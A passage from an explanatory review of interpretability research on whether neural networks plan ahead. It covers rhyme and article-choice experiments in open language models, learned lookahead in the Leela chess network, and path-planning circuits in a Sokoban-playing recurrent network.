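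They then traced features with transcoders, using a simpler version of the tool that Lindsey and colleagues applied to Haiku. In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features for the upcoming noun by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the model writes "a" by default.

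Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, without any step that works out the article. They froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. Most of the effect disappeared, so the intermediate "an" features matter.

In a similar task, the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where it must choose "is" before it writes "1". The small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose correctly. Results were worse in Spanish, where no model correctly chose "la" more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features for the coming noun. In Chinese, a noun's measure word (like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread") comes before the noun.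 Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, with higher rates in larger models.

Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models. They asked questions that suggest a noun such as "elephant", then, at the end of the question, steered the model towards another noun, such as "whale". In every model this made "a" more common and "an" rarer.

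They also tried the "is" or "are" task on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Asked how many of seven keys are left after four are lost, the steered model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone did not explain the change in number. This example was unusually strong. Across the test questions, steering changed the number in 9% of cases in one direction and in none in the other.

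### What steering the last word shows

Maar and colleagues collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They computed steering vectors from 85 of each family's lines and tested them on the other 20. Steering the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

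Other methods give similar results. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different rhyme. The larger Qwen models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Ma and Rui used activation patching. They gave models the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the opening "and hoped that", then replaced the state at "fright" with the state at "fear" from a matching prompt. One patched model finished the line with "someone would appear".

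An improvising model could produce all of these results. When it reaches the last word of the second line, it retrieves the sound that ended the first line, such as "grab it". If a researcher has replaced that sound with "-ain", the model retrieves "-ain" and finishes with a word like "pain". The intervention acts like a change to the first line's ending, and the model still improvises the rhyme.

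Maar and colleagues count the change of rhyme as evidence of forward planning, because a state at the end of the first line predictably controls a word many tokens later. Ma and Rui more cautiously describe models that respond only at the end of the first line as conditioning on the rhyme word throughout the second. The cautious interpretation is better, because any model that rhymes has to store the sound of the first rhyme somewhere, and counting that as a plan would mean that every such model plans.

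The objection is weaker against the article experiments. Steering may also make a model misread a question about an elephant as one about a whale, but the model still has to choose "a" before it writes "whale". Hanna and Ameisen avoid the problem more directly by changing features for "accountant", a word that never appears in the prompt.

A rhyme test can avoid the objection by checking the words before the rhyme, since an improvising model would choose them without regard to the rhyme. Another way is to change the model's state at the line break while leaving the last word of the first line alone.

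### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues checked the earlier words of the second line with their regeneration test, in which the model supplies a new final word without seeing the first line. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the researchers steered the second line towards another rhyme, the new word matched that rhyme at a similar rate. If steering had changed only the last word, the earlier words would not have made the new rhyme more likely.

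The test may still overstate planning. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or lamps, so a vector computed from their average states could carry some of that meaning. The vector might then lead the model to write about light, and that subject might lead it to end with an "-ight" word. The test also doesn't show how early the preparation began, since a single well-chosen word before the rhyme may be enough to raise the score.

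In Gemma 2 9B, much of the preparation for a rhyme seems to come late. After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering it towards "-ain" at the line break changed the preferred ending to "sun and rain". The two endings differ from their first word, "every" or "sun", before the rhyme word.

The researchers then removed the steering vector and replaced the outputs of two attention heads with the outputs those heads produce under steering. An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, each with its own weights over earlier positions. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the two endings. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they influence the output at only a few positions,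 usually near the end. The model therefore uses the rhyme to choose a phrase such as "sun and rain", but it may not choose that phrase until it reaches the point where the phrase starts.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process in Qwen. Near the end of the second line, certain features activate and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the rhyme. Boosting these features early made models rhyme more than two tokens sooner. Suppressing them brought the rhyming rate below 20% in all but the smallest model, even on couplets the models had previously rhymed.

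They also tested whether steering changed the earlier words in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. They took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so although steering had changed the earlier words, it hadn't clearly made them fit the new rhyme better.

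This result need not contradict the regeneration test, because the two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any preference for a rhyme had to come from the second line itself. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, which together gave the model a strong signal about the rhyme, so a slight preference in the earlier words would probably have made little difference. The simplest explanation for both results is that open models do a little backward planning, mostly over the last few words.

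Some of Hanna and Ameisen's own examples fit this explanation. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a rhyme word, such as "night", became active before the phrase "in the night". They boosted such features while models continued ordinary children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models adapted their phrasing to the added word more often. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and used a suitable phrase to lead up to the word.

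### Is there a plan at the line break?

Haiku represented the planned words at the line break. To look for similar information in open models, Ma and Rui first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word that the model would later write. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. But in ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

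Patching gave a very different result. For each of five pairs of prompts, Ma and Rui replaced the states in all layers at one position and sampled the second line 20 times. The table shows the share of these lines that used the new rhyme, for six of the models.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
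| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses what it stores at the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, patching the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break then began to work, and its success rate peaked at 63% in layer 33. This figure is uncertain because the test used only five pairs of prompts (95% interval 48% to 78%), but none of the other models shows a comparable effect.

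The negative results show again that probes can be misleading. Llama-3.1-70B's state at the line break contains information about the rhyme, but replacing that state hardly affects the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found the same problem in stories. For some models, a probe could often predict which animal the model would introduce in the next sentence. But when they replaced the whole state at the end of the prompt with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model wrote the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

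Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, three of which attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word of the first line. Patching any one head alone had no effect. In a stricter test, they changed the state at the last word and let only these five heads carry the change to the line break. The new rhyme then appeared in 57% of lines, which was 90% of the peak effect. Patching MLP layers at the line break had no effect.

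These results suggest that the heads mainly copy the sound of the first rhyme to the line break. The model could then use the copy as other models use the original, and wait until the end of the line to choose a word. In Haiku, the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" was evidence against this explanation. Ma and Rui's patching experiments tested only whether the line switched to the new rhyme, so they don't show whether Gemma-3-27B prepares for a particular word.

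Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui did not test. In both models, lines steered this way did about as well on the regeneration test as lines steered at the last word. The state at the line break therefore affects the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which makes these two the best candidates for rhyme planning among the models tested.

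Gemma 2 9B also seems to treat the two line breaks in a couplet differently. One of its features responds to words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with this rhyme, the feature is also active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, where no further rhyme is due. If the feature were active at a line break only because of the sound of the preceding word, we would expect it to be active at both. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line breaks.

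Maar and colleagues tested for a planned word rather than a sound by steering models between "light" and "night" at the line break. The two words rhyme, so a copied sound can't distinguish them. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The larger model may therefore store something like a planned word. But they computed the steering vectors from a handful of first lines written to suggest one word or the other, so the vectors may also have captured the subject of those lines.

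### Steering the line break in small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the line-break result using public transcoders and models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. For each model, he looked for features that promote a particular word, then injected one at the line break before the model wrote the final line of a four-line poem. He sampled 8,640 lines in total, with and without different parts of the intervention.

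Injecting "around" into Gemma 2 2B mostly changed the start of the next line rather than its rhyme. The line began with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the injection. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," kept the poem's original "-out" rhyme. Slightly more lines ended in the new rhyme, 38 of 720 compared with 21 without the injection. But all 38 also contained "around", while 17 of the 21 did not.

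This differs greatly from Haiku, where injecting "green" at the line break changed the end of the line. But Jacopin may have chosen the wrong features. He selected them because they promote a word in the output, so it is not surprising that they promoted it immediately. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a finished rhyme back to its causes, which is more likely to reveal a planned word.

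He therefore repeated the test with patching, which doesn't depend on choosing features. He used pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. Replacing the line-break state in Gemma 2 2B with the state from the other poem produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. This difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The states at the two line breaks differed measurably, so the model had stored something about the changed word there without using it for the rhyme.

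The patching result is good evidence against a usable rhyme plan at the line break in this model, and it agrees with Ma and Rui's results for other small models. It doesn't rule out planning at other positions, such as halfway through the line. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems for Jacopin to run the same test.

An earlier paper had seemed to show the opposite. In April, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported reproducing Haiku's planning site, the one token position where an intervention changes the planned word, in two small models. Jacopin corrected the paper in July. The intervention had worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and had no effect at the line break. Injecting a word at that last token doesn't show whether the model plans ahead, because the model writes the rhyme word next. Some of the reported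 feature activity also came from reading the wrong internal state.

### The carrot couplet and computer code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, and "habit" was one of the two words Haiku had planned.

A feature counts as planning in this study only if it promotes a particular later word and if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word between that and the later word, and makes the later word disappear. No feature met this standard for the poem. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it" combined to favour the word. Gemma seems to have improvised "habit", though this is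 one couplet in one model.

Writing code also takes some planning, because an opening bracket or a variable name often makes sense only given what comes later. Nainani and colleagues ran their test on 60 short Python tasks that the model solved correctly. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the rest were inconclusive. In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer worked.

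Another case is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid) and used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues traced its supposed plan to write the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the instructions name the tetrahedral numbers, and the model's state at a word can only reflect the text up to that word, so it can't contain a plan for this formula. A feature can evidently pass the test without representing a plan, for example because suppressing it disrupts the model. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that pass also respond to unrelated things, so the count of 13 may be too high.

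Without instruction tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps the model choose better between plans it can already form. But the comparison favours the tuned model, because they selected only tasks it had solved.

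### Why the conclusions differ

Some of the disagreement reflects model size. Hanna and Ameisen give the clearest evidence because they compare models from one family on the same simple tasks. They find that the ability to choose "an" or "is" in advance improves steadily with size. Maar and colleagues also report higher planning scores for larger models, but larger models rhyme more often, and all of the planning scores rise with rhyming ability. Their results are therefore weaker evidence that planning itself improves. The negative results from Jacopin and from Nainani and colleagues come from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, which would be expected to do little long-range planning.

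Steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but has almost no effect in the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so size does not explain the results. Something about particular Gemma models must matter, but nobody has identified it. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. Having its own token might make the line break a more convenient place to store a rhyme, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also use separate tokens and show no effect. Instruction tuning is also unlikely to be the cause, since Maar and colleagues found the effect in both the tuned and untuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These models must therefore have acquired the ability before any reinforcement learning.

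Models that don't use the line break may still plan, because they can look back at the last word of the first line whenever they need the rhyme, including several words before the end of the second line. The two Gemma models may store the same information in a second place without planning any further ahead. Ma and Rui's results are therefore better evidence of where models store the rhyme than of how many models plan.

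The tools also affect the conclusions. In Jacopin's replication of Maar and colleagues' method, steering vectors calculated in the same way had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 doesn't produce comparable interventions. His results varied even more with the transcoder he used. Only two of his seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme changed probabilities enough to affect the text, even at the most effective position. Patching avoids these problems because it inserts states that the model produced. It is encouraging that patching and steering give the same pattern in Ma and Rui's three largest models, where the line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B.

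The studies also define planning differently. A model that prepares for any "-ight" word would pass Maar and colleagues' tests but fail those of Nainani and colleagues, who require a representation of a specific word. Haiku has passed the stricter kind of test, but no one has yet shown the same in an open model over a whole line of verse. A good test would be to replace Gemma 3 27B's planned word at the line break with one that rhymes with it, such as "habit" for "rabbit", and measure whether the words in the middle of the line change to suit the new ending.

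## Learned lookahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban

Games make it easier to look for plans inside a network because researchers can identify which future moves to look for. When a language model writes a couplet, many words could end it well, so researchers have to guess which one to look for. In a good chess puzzle, only one move wins, and a chess program can list in advance the moves that should follow it. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, often has several solutions, but researchers can let a network play to the end and then check whether its earlier internal states already encoded the moves it later made.

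Of the two networks that researchers have studied most closely, the chess network learned to reproduce the results of an explicit search, while the Sokoban network learned by trial and error, with no search program involved.

### A chess network trained on the results of a search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The program, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to explore possible continuations, adding one new position at a time. At every position on the way there, it follows the move with the highest value of

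Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and c controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that evaluation into Q for every move on the path to it.

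P steers the search towards moves the network already favours, but a good result can outweigh a low P. Suppose a quiet move has P = 0.9 and an average result of 0.2 after 99 visits, while a sacrifice has P = 0.05 and a result of 0.8 after one visit. With c = 2, the quiet move scores 0.38 and the sacrifice 1.30, so the search visits the sacrifice next.

When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The network also amortizes this explicit search by training on the visit counts. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, the network learns to give that move a probability of 0.75.

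Interpretability researchers study the network on its own, without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. It was trained to predict the results of searches run by an earlier version of Leela. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. Playing strength can't show how the network chooses its moves, because very good rules of thumb might be enough to predict what a search would find.

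### Evidence for the third half-move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for the player's second move from the current position. This is the third half-move, where a half-move is a single turn by one side. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

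They wanted positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail. Starting from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those that met three conditions:

- A much smaller chess network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gave each of them at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was easy to foresee.

This selection left about 22,500 puzzles, all hard ones that Leela solves, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects below were weaker in the other 17%.

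For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that ruined the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its state at one square, in one layer, with the state from the altered position. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

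In layer 10, replacing the state at the square where the third half-move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the 61 squares left after also excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

The important square also changes from layer to layer. It is the altered square in the early layers, the square of the third half-move in the middle layers, and the square of the first move in the last layers. We would expect this order if the network works out the follow-up and then uses it to choose the first move.

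One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third half-move back to the first. It often attends from the square of the first move to the square of the third half-move. Setting the single attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In the maze, the search passed a score, the number of coins, back to the first junction. Nobody has shown that the information Leela's head passes back is also a score.

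Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, they identified the piece that would land on the square of the third half-move, then blocked the information leaving that square through the heads for that type of piece. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses information about where a piece could move from a square it hasn't reached yet.

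A probe given the square of the first move correctly predicted where the third half-move would land in 92% of the puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in 15% when applied to an untrained copy of the network. The 92% figure is so high partly because the selected puzzles leave the opponent only one obvious reply.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Patching the fifth half-move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network, so seven half-moves seems close to the limit of the network's lookahead.

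The effects depended heavily on which moves land on the same square. The square of the fifth half-move mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece that moved on the third half-move. It hardly mattered when the fifth half-move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. Cruz found the same two patterns for the third half-move and, less clearly, for the seventh. The layer-12 head also carries information back from the fifth half-move in some of these puzzles. Leela therefore seems to apply one mechanism at several distances, but the mechanism is specialized. The layer-12 head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. In three-half-move puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, no single head has a strong effect.

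Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, but a search has to compare several. To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz needed positions in which it had no clear preference between two first moves, and in which each move had a clear follow-up on different squares from the other's. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the square of the third half-move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Leela's choice in these positions therefore depends on later moves in both lines.

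However, the network may support each candidate move with its own follow-up and compare the two lines only at the very end. Its output stage scores each legal move and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so damaging one line automatically helps the other. The layer-12 head is consistent with this, because it carried information back within each line but not between them. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

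### Solutions that the last layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's network, unlike an explicit search, sometimes doesn't play the best move it has found. They read off the move the network would choose after each layer by switching off the updates of all later layers and passing the state to the usual output stage.

The moves improve in later layers, but unevenly. In a tournament between the layers, the chess rating rose only from 993 to 1,082 between layers 5 and 10, then climbed to 2,268 at the output. In one puzzle, the preferred move was a capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9, a rook move at layer 12 and finally the correct knight sacrifice. This resembles revision, but later layers may just add better rules of thumb to the earlier ones.

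In many puzzles, a middle layer prefers the winning move but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using nearly the same selection as Jenner and colleagues. The corresponding set of solved puzzles has 23,601. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet move.

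Lookahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. As in solved puzzles, the square of the third half-move had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. A probe recovered the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 62% of the forgotten puzzles, the attention weight that connects the third half-move to the first mattered more than the rest of its head. In 63%, the right move still ranked first after the last attention update, so the final MLP update replaced it.

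Sandmann and colleagues scored moves with the hand-written evaluation terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, to find out which kinds of moves the late layers favour. Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent. Late layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

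This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe moves contributes to the problem, since random steering directions helped far less. It doesn't show that the preference alone had hidden 71.7% of the solutions, because bold moves are usually right in chess puzzles and a push towards them should help even where the network has found no solution. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. It gained 519 puzzles in total and lost 129 that it had been getting right.

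The preference does not seem to have come from the search that produced the training data. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the winning move. The network would have learned the right answer if such positions had occurred in training. They were probably too rare, and a preference that suits most games carried over to them, which is the expected weakness of amortization.

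Even a very shallow search would help. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the winning chances is higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a program could pick the correct move of the two by running the network once on each resulting position and comparing the estimates.

### A Sokoban network that gains from extra time

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

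Researchers here study a network design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues published in 2019. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version with only 1.29 million parameters for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). The network has three layers, each of which keeps an internal state for every square of the grid. It updates each square's state using the current picture of the board and the states of that square and its immediate neighbours. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times with the same weights, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its state after the move, so it can continue developing a plan instead of starting again.

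Training used reinforcement learning. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave the network the rules of the game, example solutions or a search program.

Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra time to think by showing it the starting position repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Six of these thinking steps, or 18 ticks, raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

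The network also gains planning time on its own by walking in circles. Early in a level, the agent sometimes circles without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that normally occur in the first five steps. The researchers also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, and these replaced much of the circling with waiting. When a circle begins, the network's plan is usually worse than at the same point in other levels, but it then improves faster than usual. Circling therefore works as a crude, learned stopping rule because it tends to delay the first push while the plan is still poor.

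### Reading and changing the plan

These statements about the plan rest on probes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) introduced two that make predictions for each square. One predicts which way the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does. The other predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. With similar probes, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

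Bush and colleagues followed the arrows from tick to tick. Some paths grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at the same time. In some levels a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it, apparently because something blocked the short one. Over 15 extra ticks at the start of a level, the arrows matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time only once the researchers could decode its plans well with the probes.

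To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's internal state so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Changes of the same size in random directions succeeded in about 30% of trials for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's.

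These levels were simple and made by hand. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction of a single push, and the agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49% of cases on average. In many of the failures, the new direction would have left a box stuck against a wall. In 82.5% of cases, the agent followed at least one of the three alternative directions. The network usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering, which also shows that it keeps recomputing the plan during play.

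### How the network builds a path

The Sokoban network's state has 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified 59 of them as path channels. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. When the researchers erased the memory of the path channels at every step, the network's success rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41%.

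The network starts a plan at the objects on the board. The weights that process the input image respond to boxes, targets and the agent by increasing the activations of the path channels on adjacent squares. This produces short pieces of path leading away from the boxes and towards the targets.

Other weights then extend each piece one square at a time. In a "box right" channel, one set of weights copies a high number to the next square on the right, which continues a path from a box. Another set copies it to the left, which traces a path back from a target. Weaker weights copy activity between channels for different directions, so a path can turn but usually goes straight while it can. Walls and targets add negative numbers that stop the path from running through them. In effect, these weights encode the part of the game's rules that determines where a box ends up after a push.

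If two routes are possible from the same square, their channels inhibit each other. In a simplified version with invented weights, a small lead grows into a decision because each direction's new value at every update is twice its own old value minus the other direction's old value, kept between 0 and 1.

| Update | Down | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
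| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In a level with two equally good routes, the unmodified network settled on one within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. These connections inhibit only channels for pushes in the near future. Separate long-term channels represent later pushes, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and then another box down across the same square.

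The network can also erase part of a planned path. In one large level, a path traced back from a target went straight up, turned, and hit a wall. Activations at the wall were negative, and the weights that normally extend a path spread these negative values back along the dead end. This weakened the path as far back as an earlier junction, where the other branch took over and led to the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the path remained and the network tried to connect it straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned push had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activations. Making the activations at that square positive kept the push in the plan in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Short-term activations also fade for other reasons, such as competition from another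 direction.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension weights, and most showed clear inhibition between directions. However, activity fades as a path gets longer, and the original network fails on zigzag levels of 16 × 16 squares or more. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 × 25.

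### Which parts of a search are present

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting how good each one is and picking the best. They found no number in the state that represented the value of a plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones in which an A\* search explores more positions. The 2025 results show that pieces of path do compete at a junction, but finished, scored plans do not compete with each other.

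The strength of a path's activity works partly as a score. It rises when the path connects to a target and falls when the path hits a wall, but it doesn't measure length, even though the agent loses points for every step. The researchers gave the network two unfinished paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because it had stronger activity on arrival. When the longer path had three squares missing instead, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, the network tends to choose short paths because they take fewer updates to complete. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the strengths as a learned value function and call the network a mesa-optimizer. Whether that label fits depends on how much a score has to represent.

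| Part of a search | Leela's network | Sokoban network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several candidates | two lines at once, in selected positions | several pieces of path at once |
| A score | a number for each legal move at the output; none found for a whole line | strength of the path, which ignores its length |
| Passing results back | attention from the first move's square to later ones | activity that spreads along the path |
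| Choosing | possibly only at the output | inhibition between directions |
| Revision | the preferred move changes between layers, for unknown reasons | walls erase blocked paths |
| Stopping rule | none, always 15 layers | three ticks per move, plus circling |

The Sokoban network has a version of every part, and researchers can trace most of them to particular weights. The evidence for Leela is thinner, partly because its network is about 80 times larger. Even for Sokoban, the account is incomplete. It doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, and small, irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change which plan the network follows.

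### Differences from language models

Leela's network is a transformer, so a language model could in principle learn attention heads that do the same job. But Leela can store a future move at the square where the piece will land, since that square is in the input from the start, and every square can attend to every other. A language model has no position for a future rhyme word until it writes the word, and information in the model moves only forward through the text.

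The training differs even more. Leela's network learns from the result of a search through possible continuations of every position, including how much of the search went to each rejected move. A language model in ordinary training learns only from the token that came next, not from the rhymes a poet tried and rejected. Lookahead in Leela is therefore weak evidence that next-token training would produce lookahead too.

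The Sokoban network's architecture is less like a language model's. It applies the same weights at every tick, so weights that extend a path by one square can extend it further with each tick. A typical language model has different weights in each layer and a fixed number of layers per token, which limits how many steps of a search it could carry out before writing the next token. The Sokoban network also connects neighbouring squares, which suits a game where boxes move one square at a time. Repeated ticks may not be essential for planning, since Bush and colleagues report evidence of it in a version with a single tick per move and in a ResNet, a standard type of image network that has no memory between moves.

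Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have a training stage more like Leela's. The model samples several chains of steps for each problem, and training makes the chains that reach a correct answer more likely. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to learning from a search, but with an important weakness. Leela's search can discover a sacrifice that the network rated as unlikely, because one good result raises the move's Q, and the search then visits it more. The reasoning model's chains are sampled independently, so a good result in one doesn't direct the sampling of the others. If a model rarely starts on the right path, training rarely rewards that path, so a bias as strong as Leela's toward safe moves could persist on the problems where it does the most harm.

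## How much search fits into one forward pass

A language model goes through its layers once for each token, however hard the choice is. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers, so any search it performs before writing the next token has to fit into them. The walker in the maze, by contrast, can study the floor plan for as long as the stopping rule allows, and a chess program can search a hard position for an hour.

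### Steps that depend on each other

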